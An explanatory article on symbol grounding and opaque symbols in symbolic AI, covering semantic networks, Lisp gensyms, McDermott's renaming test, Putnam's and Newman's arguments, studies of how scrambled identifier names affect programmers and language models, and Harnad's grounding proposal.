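# Symbol grounding and opaque symbols in symbolic AI: who should name and build a system's units of knowledge

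## What is a symbol in an AI program, and when is it opaque?

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI in which programs store knowledge as separate tokens, called *symbols*, such as DOG or BIRD, and reason by comparing and combining them according to rules that depend only on their form. It took shape in the mid-1950s and was the field's main approach for about three decades. A symbol's *label* is the human-readable name attached to it. Programmers mostly chose English words as labels, so a person who opened one of these programs could read much of its contents, although the program itself made no use of the English.

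People have argued since the 1970s about this gap between what the person reads and what the machine uses. They ask what the labels contribute, how a symbol could mean anything to the system that uses it, and whether people should write a system's units of knowledge or let the system build them. Neural networks, which learn from data and store what they learn as numerical connection strengths, have since replaced symbolic programs in most of AI, and researchers now ask similar questions about the units inside these networks.

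### How a symbolic program stores knowledge

A symbolic program reasons from a *knowledge base*, its stored facts and rules. One of the oldest ways to lay out a knowledge base is the *semantic network*, a set of nodes that stand for concepts, joined by labelled links. According to the textbook chapter *What Are Semantic Networks?*, Ross Quillian introduced the term in a 1968 doctoral thesis on human memory for word meanings. The chapter's main example comes from later work by Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins, in which an IS-A link runs from CANARY up to BIRD and another from BIRD up to ANIMAL. The BIRD node carries the property "can fly" and the CANARY node carries "can sing".

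A program can work out that canaries fly without anyone entering that fact. It checks the CANARY node, finds nothing about flying, follows the IS-A link to BIRD and finds the property there. Programmers call this *inheritance*. A property lower in the tree overrides one higher up, so the OSTRICH node has the property "can't fly" and the search stops there. Collins and Quillian also meant the network as a model of human memory. People in their experiments took about 1.17 seconds to accept that a canary is a bird and 1.23 seconds to accept that it is an animal, which lies one link further away. Later experiments cast doubt on the model in that form.

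In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that facts in such small pieces could not account for the speed and power of common sense, and he proposed a larger unit, the *frame*. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation. Its upper part holds whatever is always true of the situation. Its lower part has *slots*, which the program fills with the details of the case at hand. Most slots start out with a default value, which is replaced if a story mentions something else. In the frame for an American child's birthday party, the default games are hide-and-seek and pin the tail on the donkey, and the default decorations are balloons, favors and crepe paper. The slot for the present has conditions (it must please the host, and someone must buy it and wrap it) but no default. Minsky left it empty on purpose. The empty slot works as an open question, to which the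 program can connect a sentence such as "She wondered if he would like a kite".

An *if-then rule* pairs a condition with an action. Minsky discusses an example from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis on understanding children's stories. Jane plans to give Jack a kite, and a friend warns her that Jack already has one and will make her "take it back". The program has to work out which kite "it" refers to. Under Charniak's rule, roughly, if a person P might not like a present X, the program watches for X being returned to the store, and if that happens or someone suggests it, the program records that P does not like X. P and X are variables. Once the program substitutes Jack for P and the new kite for X, it can tell that "it" means the new kite.

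### Symbols and gensyms in Lisp

All three notations depend on matching. To conclude that canaries fly, the search only has to detect that the BIRD at the end of one link is the same token as the BIRD that has the property of flying. Lisp, the programming language used for much of this work on hand-built programs, makes that explicit.

 

McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, built Lisp on *atomic symbols*, which are strings of capital letters and digits. Mathematicians usually use single letters, but McCarthy allowed whole words because programs often need hundreds of different symbols, while the IBM 704 computer could print only 47 characters, and because English words are easier for a programmer to remember. Lisp ignores the structure of a name as a string of characters, so it treats APPLE PIE NUMBER 3, one of McCarthy's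 examples, as no more similar to APPLE PIE NUMBER 4 than to ABA. The basic test for comparing two atomic symbols, *eq*, returns true if they are the same symbol and false otherwise.

Similarly, McCarthy points out that renaming a function's variables doesn't change the function, as long as the renaming is consistent and different variables keep different names. For example, the function that takes x and y and returns y² + x is the same as the one that takes u and v and returns v² + u. The renaming test applies much the same idea to a whole knowledge base, replacing a program's labels with meaningless ones to see what content remains.

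Lisp can supply the meaningless names itself. A *gensym* is a new symbol with a generated name, such as G1073. According to the Common Lisp HyperSpec's *Function GENSYM*, the name consists of the letter G, or another prefix the programmer requests, followed by a number from a counter. Gensyms are usually used by macros, which are pieces of code that write other code. A macro often needs a temporary variable whose name the programmer is not already using. GNU's *Creating Symbols*, a manual page for another version of Lisp, lists G1000, G1001 and G1002 as typical results and notes that the name of such a symbol matters only when Lisp prints it. Lisp also uses the spelling of an ordinary label to recognise that CANARY typed in two places is one symbol, but after that G1000 would work just as well in the program.

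### What it means for a symbol to designate something

If the spelling of CANARY plays no part in the reasoning, something else has to make the token stand for canaries. Newell and Simon (1975) gave an influential account of what that might be in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976. They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions made up of symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

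Their central notion is *designation*. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. If the object is a process and the system can carry it out, the system *interprets* the expression. Symbols are arbitrary in that any symbol can designate any expression.

Newell and Simon took their model of designation from list processing, a programming technique from 1956 in which a list in the computer's memory holds the addresses of other lists. Any part of the program that has a list's address can reach that list. They recall colleagues asking where the data were, meaning which list finally held the content. There was no such list, only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

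This explains well how CANARY designates the properties stored under it, but it is harder to explain how CANARY designates the bird. A program without sensors cannot affect a canary, and its behaviour does not change when the canary does. Newell and Simon's definition covers objects outside the machine, but an address leads only to another place inside it. According to Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, representation depends instead on use. A data structure represents something because all the procedures that process it transform it in ways that fit an interpretation. This account does not specify who supplies the interpretation.

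Newell and Simon based the *physical symbol system hypothesis* on their definition. The hypothesis is that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The claim of necessity is that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when people analyse it, to be a physical symbol system. The claim of sufficiency is that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They set a human standard for general intelligence, which requires behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

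Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence for sufficiency was working programs, and their evidence for necessity was psychologists' success in modelling human problem solving with symbols. They also counted the lack of specific rival hypotheses as evidence. That last piece of evidence has weakened the most, because neural networks became a rival with working systems. For the question of who should name a system's symbols, the hypothesis matters mainly because a physical symbol system can satisfy all of Newell and Simon's conditions without a single label that a person can read.

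### Harnad's definition of a symbol system

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gives a stricter definition, drawn from the work of Newell, other defenders of symbolic theories of mind and the founders of the theory of computation. In summary, his eight conditions require a symbol system to consist of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, determine what happens to the tokens based only on their shape, not their meaning. Simple tokens combine into composite strings. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, for example by reading the tokens as objects and the strings as states of affairs.

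Harnad uses a thermostat to show what falls outside the definition. It turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, and an onlooker might describe it as following an if-then rule, but no part of the thermostat contains that rule. Charniak's rule about unwanted presents, by contrast, would be stored in the knowledge base as a structure that other parts of the program can inspect or change. The interpretation also has to hold across the system, not just for one isolated piece. Harnad denied on that ground that neural networks were symbol systems. People can interpret single states inside a network, but in his view those states do not separate and recombine according to a formal syntax.

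The last condition requires only that an interpretation be possible. The system need not have any use for that interpretation, and Harnad thought that the meaning in a purely symbolic program is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads, as it is with the words in a book. Nor does any person need to know the interpretation, since a message in an unbroken code also has a systematic meaning.

### Three questions about a symbol

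Arguments about whether an AI program's symbols "really mean" anything often run three questions together:

- Who chose the label?
- What ties the symbol to the things it stands for, without a human interpreter? This is the question of *grounding*.
- Can a person find out what the symbol stands for? This is a question about the system's *transparency*, the degree to which people can tell what its internal states stand for and how they produce its behaviour.

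How readable a symbol's label is to people is poor evidence of whether the symbol means anything to the program. Suppose an engineer connects a thermometer to a program, and the program stores each reading under the symbol G1073. Nobody chose that label, and it means nothing to a reader. But the stored value rises and falls with the temperature, and anyone who traces the wire can work out what the symbol stands for. In Collins and Quillian's network, a person chose the label CANARY and any English speaker can read it, but nothing connects the symbol to a bird.

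"Semantic opacity" has no settled definition. In the sense that matters for reading and repairing a system, a symbol is *opaque* when people cannot tell what it stands for from either its label or its place in the system. The philosopher W. V. Quine's "referential opacity" is a different concept. It describes contexts such as "the astronomer believes that...", where replacing one name for an object with another, such as "Morning Star" with "Evening Star", can turn a true sentence into a false one.

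Some *hand-written* symbols, whose labels, links and rules people entered, are opaque, and some *system-made* symbols, which the system creates from its data or its own search, are readable. *What's in a Link* (Woods, 1975) describes a node with one link to the concept TELEPHONE and another to the concept BLACK. A person built the node using plain English words, yet it could stand for the idea of a black telephone, the claim that all telephones are black, or the claim that some are.

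Links can be just as unclear. Woods imagines an entry for John with a link HEIGHT to 6 FEET and a link HIT to MARY. The first gives an attribute's value and the second records something John did, but the notation doesn't distinguish them, and a program that treats them alike will draw bad inferences. Even IS-A had several meanings in practice. *What is-a is and isn't*, an article in the magazine *Computer*, catalogues the common ones, points out differences between systems that look very similar, and suggests breaking the link into its component meanings.

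Patrick Winston wrote a program at MIT that inferred the concept of an arch from network-like descriptions of physical structures. The program built the concept from the same kind of nodes and links as the descriptions, so a person who could read the descriptions could also read the concept.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | CANARY, with an IS-A link to BIRD, in Collins and Quillian's network | Woods's node with links to TELEPHONE and BLACK |
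| **System-made** | The concept of an arch that Winston's program inferred | G1000, in a printout without the code that produced it |

Whether a symbol is opaque depends on the reader and the information available to them, as well as on the symbol. A programmer who has the macro's source code may quickly see that G1000 holds, say, a running total, and then the symbol is no longer opaque to that programmer. Opacity also depends on scale, because one gensym is easy to trace, but thousands that link mostly to one another may be more than anyone can trace.

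Woods's partial remedy for unclear nodes was an extra link, called EGO, that records what a node is meant to stand for, such as "John's height". The link was to help the human researcher at first, and eventually the system as well. But somebody has to write the entry correctly, and a program can still use the node in a way that does not fit its entry.

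## What do a programmer's names add to a program?

Naming a symbol BIRD does not change how a Lisp program matches it, but the name does affect the people who read the program, including its author. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, argued that this effect was harming the field. He placed AI "on the border of crackpottery" and criticised three habits of sloppy thinking, all of which he admitted sharing.

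### Wishful mnemonics and the renaming test

One of these habits was the *wishful mnemonic*, a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to show, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. He also complained that the name of the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's program from the late 1950s, had caused a lot of needless excitement. He suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

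The same test works on stored knowledge. Suppose a semantic network has an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. In English this looks like a small truth about happiness. McDermott renamed STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and remarked that the result, IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "looks much more dubious".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, took the test further in a 2007 essay, *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences. Replacing all three names gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Yudkowsky writes that deleted names "don't grow back", and no reader could tell from what remains whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

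Yudkowsky also asks whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after someone deleted it. A program that only stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen cannot recover that fact until a person types it in again. This test differs from renaming, and a program can pass one and fail the other. A calculator can still work out the sum after its names are scrambled. Clear English labels do not help a stored table of sums replace a missing entry.

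Nearly every program, including good ones, looks dubious when its names are replaced with gensyms. A chess program with scrambled names is very hard to read but plays exactly as well as before. So the look of IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) is weak evidence against the program that contains it. McDermott's advice to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034 is a fairer test, because someone then has to argue from what G0034 does that it implements part of understanding.

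### Four facts without their names

A small knowledge base shows what stays the same when symbols are renamed. It has four facts and one rule, which marks two things as alike if they belong to the same kind.

| | With labels | With gensyms |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | ISA(DOG, ANIMAL) | G6(G1, G4) |
| Fact | ISA(CAT, ANIMAL) | G6(G2, G4) |
| Fact | ISA(ROSE, PLANT) | G6(G3, G5) |
| Fact | CHASES(DOG, CAT) | G7(G1, G2) |
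| Rule | If ISA(x, z) and ISA(y, z), then ALIKE(x, y) | If G6(x, z) and G6(y, z), then G8(x, y) |
| Conclusion | ALIKE(DOG, CAT) | G8(G1, G2) |

The program on the right reaches every conclusion that the program on the left does, in the same number of steps. Neither concludes that a dog is like a rose, or that G1 is like G3.

Some content survives when the programmer's names are removed. Without the CHASES fact, swapping DOG and CAT throughout would leave the set of facts unchanged, so nothing in the knowledge base distinguishes the two. ROSE is already distinct because it is the only member of its kind. Adding CHASES(DOG, CAT) distinguishes DOG, which chases, from CAT, which is chased, because the swap would now produce CHASES(CAT, DOG), which is not among the facts.

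But they are no more than that, because the renamed facts are equally true of three firms in two industries. G1 and G2 could be shipping companies, G3 a brewery, G4 the shipping industry and G5 the brewing industry, with G6 meaning "operates in" and G7 meaning "is suing". All four facts would then hold, and the rule would correctly pick out the two firms that share an industry.

The general principle is that consistent renaming changes a program's answers only by the same renaming. Write K for the whole knowledge base, rules included, and r for a renaming that never gives two symbols the same new name. Then

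K entails a statement S exactly when r(K) entails r(S).

This is because each step in a derivation depends only on whether two tokens are the same or different, which the renaming preserves. The renaming therefore turns a derivation from K, line by line, into a derivation from r(K), and undoing it turns the derivation back. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar point by renaming the nodes of a causal diagram.

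Renaming a program's symbols leaves its behavior unchanged only if the renaming reaches every place where a symbol occurs and the program uses the spelling only to tell symbols apart. A program that sorts its symbols alphabetically, or looks DOG up in an English dictionary, may behave differently afterwards. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same principle for ordinary code, but leaves out cases where a name affects how the running program looks something up or interacts with anything outside it.

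Modern planning programs meet the conditions. A planner takes a formal description of a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every action, relation and object name in 360 planning tasks with random strings. The renaming makes no difference to conventional planners, and the best of the three compared solves 234 of the tasks with either set of names.

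### Does a large knowledge base fix its own meanings?

One reply is that four facts are too few. In the late 1970s, Patrick Hayes proposed writing down people's everyday understanding of the physical world in logic. He thought a symbol's meaning came from its inferential connections to other symbols, so a sparse set of axioms would allow many unintended readings and a dense one would exclude most of them. Douglas Lenat made a similar argument for Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter a very large body of common-sense knowledge by hand.

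This clearly has some merit, since the CHASES fact removed one ambiguity and more facts would remove others. If the knowledge base also included the facts that every G1 has four of something, each ending in several of something else, and that every G1 has two parents that are also G1s, shipping companies would soon no longer fit. Someone looking for another sensible reading of a million such facts might never find one.

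The mathematician Max Newman had already objected in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like. Newman replied that a claim about structure alone contains almost no information. The claim that *some* relation with a given pattern holds among a set of things is true of any set with enough members, because in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation.

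For example, the four facts are all true if G1 to G5 are, in order, a teaspoon, the Danube, a left shoe, the number nine and Saturn, and G6 and G7 are defined as follows. G6 is the relation that holds only between the teaspoon and nine, between the Danube and nine, and between the shoe and Saturn. G7 is the relation that holds only between the teaspoon and the Danube. The same method works for a consistent knowledge base with a million symbols, though it needs more objects and a much longer list of pairs.

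Newman's argument is much weaker once somebody fixes the meaning of even one relation from outside. If G7 has to mean "chases", the teaspoon no longer fits. The facts are then a real claim about the world, though a police officer and a thief could still take the places of the dog and the cat.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a related conclusion from the other direction in the late 1970s and early 1980s. One version of his model-theoretic argument starts from the intended reading and builds a rival:

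1. Pair every object in the world with an object, possibly a different one, so that no two objects share a partner.
2. Let each name stand for the partner of whatever it stood for before.
3. Let each relation hold between two partners exactly when it held between the original objects.

Every sentence keeps its truth value, because the changes to the names and the changes to the relations cancel out. Putnam reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as before. The argument holds for any number of sentences.

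An obvious complaint is that such readings are absurd, and in 1984 the philosopher David Lewis developed it into a serious reply. He argued that some properties, such as being a cat, are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for what a word means. Another reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence about causes to the theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted just as "cat" can. Lewis objected that the causal link has to exist, whether or not the theory mentions it.

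On this last point, Lewis's position is more convincing for AI programs. If a programmer types in the fact that cats cause the symbol CAT, Putnam's method reinterprets that fact along with all the others. But if a camera makes the program store a new fact whenever a cat walks past, reinterpreting the stored facts does not change what the camera responds to. Hayes also thought that connections to sensing and movement would help exclude unwanted readings. Hayes and Lenat were right that more facts leave fewer readings that a person would take seriously, but they had no argument that facts alone, however many, could reduce the possible readings to one.

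### Recovering deleted names

People reading a program without meaningful names look for patterns they already know rather than considering far-fetched interpretations, and they can sometimes work out the names this way.

Corrêa and colleagues saw this happen with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text). In its written reasoning, the model frequently identified a scrambled planning task from its structure, although every name was a random string. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It consistently identified four of the eight types of task and never identified the other four. On the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with the original ones, so it could often solve a problem without identifying it.

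Recovering particular names is much harder. Companies often replace the names in their software with meaningless ones before release, to make the software harder to copy. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to restore the original names in code from 51 Java projects. Under the best conditions, the models got 16.42% of the names exactly right. They did best on fields, the variables that belong to an object, with up to 32.93% right. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a model got no credit for writing *getResource* where the programmer had written *getURL*.

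The models could also read names from standard Java libraries, whereas a fully renamed knowledge base would have no readable names. In one example, a model correctly renamed a method from *g* to *isReadable*, and the method's code still called *canRead*. A few fixed names let the models guess others, much as fixing one relation weakens Newman's objection.

### What names do for people who read code

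Most of the experimental evidence on names comes from ordinary programming, where researchers call the names of variables and functions *identifiers*. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, tested whether whole words help people find bugs. Their example of why they might is a login function that ends like this:

`return username == user and password == user`

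The mistake, comparing the password with the user's name, is fairly easy to see. It is much harder to see in the same line with short names:

`return u == u1 and p == u1`

In the experiment, 72 professional C# developers each looked for one bug in each of six short functions. The identifiers were whole words such as *request*, abbreviations such as *rqs*, or single letters assigned in alphabetical order, and every developer worked with all three styles. In three functions the bug was a semantic defect, meaning the code was valid but did the wrong thing. In the other three it was a syntax error, such as a missing bracket or semicolon. Developers could see only seven lines at a time and pressed the space bar when they found the bug.

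| Identifiers | Semantic defects found per minute | Syntax errors found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Abbreviations | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Letters | 0.66 | 1.96 |

Developers found semantic defects about 19% faster when names were whole words than when they were letters, a small to medium effect (p = .004). The median time was 84 seconds with words and 100 with letters. Abbreviations did no better than letters, and the differences for syntax errors were not statistically significant.

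The study is limited because its functions were only 15 lines long and the researchers excluded 63 of the 135 people who finished. But it probably understates the effect of a complete renaming, because a comment at the top of each function described its purpose and listed what the short names meant, and a printout full of gensyms has no such comment. Developers who saw whole-word names spent less time on the comments.

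A study of 88 Java developers, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, found that longer, more descriptive names helped people find a semantic defect about 14% faster but made no such difference for syntax errors. However, It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes controlled experiments in which different variable names made no significant difference to how well people could modify code. An accompanying survey found that programmers strongly associate certain single letters with certain types and meanings, so even a one-letter name may not be a true gensym.

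Names seem to matter less when people only need to trace what a program does. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), researchers asked people to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports the results for the 50 computer science students who took part. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original code, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Scrambling the order of the code's steps lowered accuracy more, to 34.2%. But meaningless names affected beginners more, lowering their accuracy from 34.2% to 26.7%.

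This may be because names record what the programmer intended. Someone predicting an output needs only the code, but someone looking for a semantic defect has to compare what the code does with what it should do. In the login function, the reader can tell from the name *password* what belongs on the other side of the comparison. Without names or comments, a mistake and a deliberate choice can look the same. The problem is worse in a knowledge base, where a reader can see that ISA(ROSE, ANIMAL) is wrong but can't tell whether G6(G3, G4) is.

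### Language models and scrambled names

A language model, unlike a conventional planner, takes the spelling of a name as part of its input, so renaming can change its answers even when the program or problem is otherwise the same.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to summarise code with its original names and again with those names scrambled. Given a program for the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o explained the game and how a player wins. When the names were scrambled, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its average score for summaries of this kind of code fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have names like *a* and *n*, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

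The models also got worse at predicting outputs, which in principle depend only on the code. In a first test on the contest problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. Part of the reason seems to be that familiar names prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working one out. When Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs to these problems, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer to the *old* input in nine cases with the original names and in three with misleading ones.

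*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a system guessed which file contained a bug from the files' paths alone. Its first guess was right 24.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones but kept the folder structure, its accuracy fell to 1.2%.

A misleading name can also lead a model towards a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues gave models code with identifiers borrowed from an unrelated program, and the models' output often shifted towards what those names suggested. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or trained the models further. It was smaller when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer.

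Names help models most when they fit the data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave five language models tables of scientific measurements and asked them to predict a missing number from examples. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With five examples, the correct column names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than no names. With 100 examples, the correct names added only 0.04, because the numbers already provided most of the information.

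Ma and colleagues also built tasks in which two inputs had the same value in every example, so nothing in the examples distinguished them, just as nothing in the first three facts distinguished DOG from CAT. A symbolic program has no basis for choosing between such inputs. The models relied on the names to choose, and the predicted relation reversed when the researchers swapped the names.

The dependence is weaker in some stronger models. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, random names cut the number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved from 157 to 93 and the number GPT-5 solved from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini used many more reasoning steps to reach that total. Meaningless symbols can even help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, by Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), models wrote programs to solve planning problems and sometimes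 did better after the researchers rewrote facts like (at dog kitchen) as (p2 o1 o3).

### How names shaped AI's view of its own progress

McDermott worried mainly about individual programmers fooling themselves. Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist, thought the whole field's vocabulary had this effect. In a 1997 account of his years in AI, he described terms such as "planning" as having both a technical and an everyday meaning. Inside a program, "planning" meant a particular kind of data structure and the procedures that built it. But researchers got part of their sense of achievement from the word's everyday meaning, and an invented word would not have given them that.

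Agre thought the double meaning also protected ideas from criticism. AI researchers could describe almost any orderly behaviour as the result of a plan. If a critic said that people mostly do not get through the day by making and carrying out plans, researchers took this as a denial that behaviour has any coherent cause. As a student, Agre found it very hard to think of alternatives. It helped to keep detailed notes on everyday activities, such as washing the dishes, and to invent terms for what he found. For example, he used "hassles" for small troubles that kept recurring in a routine. Once he had the word, he began noticing hassles elsewhere.

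Agre did not think researchers were deliberately deceptive, and they had a reasonable defence. They saw any particular planning mechanism as provisional and invited critics to build a better one. On that view, a name like PLAN marks the problem a program is meant to address. The name becomes misleading when people take it as a description of what the program already does.

In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's phrase in "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", which lists "the lure of wishful mnemonics" as one of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. She extended his complaint from the names of program parts to the names of the tests used to evaluate programs. A high score on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in its name easily leads to headlines claiming that machines read better than people, even if the benchmark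 covers only a narrow part of that ability.

Researchers can also apply a version of McDermott's test to benchmarks. Le, Pham and colleagues have released a copy of a code benchmark with its identifiers systematically replaced, so that a model is less able to score well by recognising familiar names.

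## What is the symbol grounding problem, and has it been solved?

Adding facts to a knowledge base rules out some interpretations of its symbols but never leaves just one, so something besides the facts has to connect the symbols to the world. Harnad gave the classic account of this *symbol grounding problem* in a 1990 paper. The problem is how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself, and not only to the people who read it.

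### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad started from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and receiving questions written in Chinese. He follows rules that tell him which characters to send back, based only on the characters' shapes. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside cannot tell his replies from a native speaker's. Searle still does not understand Chinese, and he argued that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either.

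Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Searle was concerned with understanding, and he aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad asked only how a symbol could mean something without an interpreter. He directed the question at purely symbolic systems and expected it to have an answer.

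Harnad's own example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages using word frequencies, their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task was impossible for someone with no first language, even with access to all of Chinese literature, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

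In a 1996 answer to a student, *Re: Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad explained that the programmer's interpretation isn't enough because it leads to a regress. A sentence in a book means something because a reader understands it. If the reader's thoughts also got their meaning from an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on.

The regress shows that people's thoughts must get their meaning in some other way, but not that a useful program needs symbols with a meaning of their own. Harnad accepted this in a footnote to the 1990 paper, writing that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind and that an automated dictionary can do without it. But he suspected that grounded symbols would make some programs work better, especially in robotics and machine vision.

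Harnad had noticed that a program could answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then fail to "know" that a phone stays where it is when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Adding a rule about phones only delays the next such failure. Harnad thought programmers overlooked the problem because they read their own meanings into the symbols. He suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that they train their computers in Chinese code, which would have much the same effect as McDermott's gensyms. Failures like the one with the phone are weak evidence that the programs lacked a connection to the world, because models trained only on text now answer many such questions well.

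### From horses to zebras

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended the symbolic theory of mind, answered that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Many who shared his view pictured the mind as a self-contained symbol manipulator that only needs cameras and other devices attached to it. Harnad replied that finding the right connection is nearly the whole problem of explaining the mind. If every definition in the Chinese dictionary already had that connection to the world, a learner would hardly need the words it defines.

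Fodor's answer is not wrong, but it does not explain the hard part. Harnad tried to explain that part with a three-stage proposal, which he illustrated with horses.

The first stage lets a system tell things apart. A horse casts a shape on the retina, or on a camera's sensor, and the system keeps an analogue copy of it, which Harnad calls an *iconic representation*. The system can measure how much two horses differ by laying one copy over the other and finding the mismatch, without identifying what either of them is.

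These copies are not enough to identify a horse, because there are too many of them and they differ only gradually from copies of mules and donkeys. The second stage therefore keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from anything the system might confuse with them. The result is a *categorical representation*, which works as a horse detector, and the system gives it an arbitrary name. Harnad suggested using a neural network to find these features. The network receives many copies along with feedback about their correct names, and it adjusts the weight of each feature until it names the copies correctly.

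Harnad did not think that either stage produced meaning yet. A name that appears whenever a horse does is only a reliable response. In the third stage, the system combines names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, the system can store

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

and "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two names. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could then recognise one at first sight. Harnad thought that the rest of a language could be built up by combination in the same way.

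A system like this still passes the renaming test. An engineer could rename "horse" as G1 without harm, as long as the detector's output was renamed too. But connecting G1 to the donkey detector would change what the system does when it sees a horse.

Harnad proposed two tests of success. The system must meet his formal conditions for a symbol system, and its behaviour must show that it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Passing both would not guarantee that the system had subjective meaning. Harnad (1993) repeated this caution in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, writing that grounding "does not equal meaning". He also wrote that neural networks were only one candidate for connecting names to things.

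Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word like "horse" to a stored image only links one internal representation to another, and doesn't explain what connects the image to actual horses. Harnad did address this connection, arguing that horses cause the images and that the detector develops through a history of dealing with horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account also relies on causes and history, so they disagree with Harnad less than it seems.

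However, causes alone don't determine what counts as a mistake. If a donkey at dusk sets off the horse detector, some standard has to make that an error, or the detector could equally well stand for "horse, or donkey at dusk". In Harnad's scheme, the standard comes from feedback during training, which normally comes from a person who already knows what a horse is.

### Does help from the designer count?

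In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 review of eight proposals, Taddeo and Floridi treated this kind of help as disqualifying. Under their *zero semantical commitment condition*, a machine may start with sensors, memory and learning procedures, but its designer may not build in any meanings, and nobody may supply them later.

They apply the condition to an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks, and ask where PERC would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If a person trains the networks with chosen examples and corrections, the category comes from that person. If the networks group the data without corrections, they still need built-in biases and feature detectors, and someone has to check whether the groups make sense.

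The condition also rules out a simulation of the zebra idea by Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and colleagues, because their neural network learned from a trainer who already knew the right answers. The network had 49 inputs that served as a retina and six that received words. It learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, then to name them, and finally to connect those names with new words, for example that a square is "symmetric". A word with no picture of its own could thus inherit grounding from one that had a picture.

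Taddeo and Floridi's strictest verdict is on a robot proposed by Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen. The robot plots its distance from an object over time and, without anyone correcting it, groups curves with similar shapes. These groups match events such as chasing, contact and escape. Taddeo and Floridi still reject the robot as a solution because its designer supplied the axes of the graph and the conventions for plotting on it.

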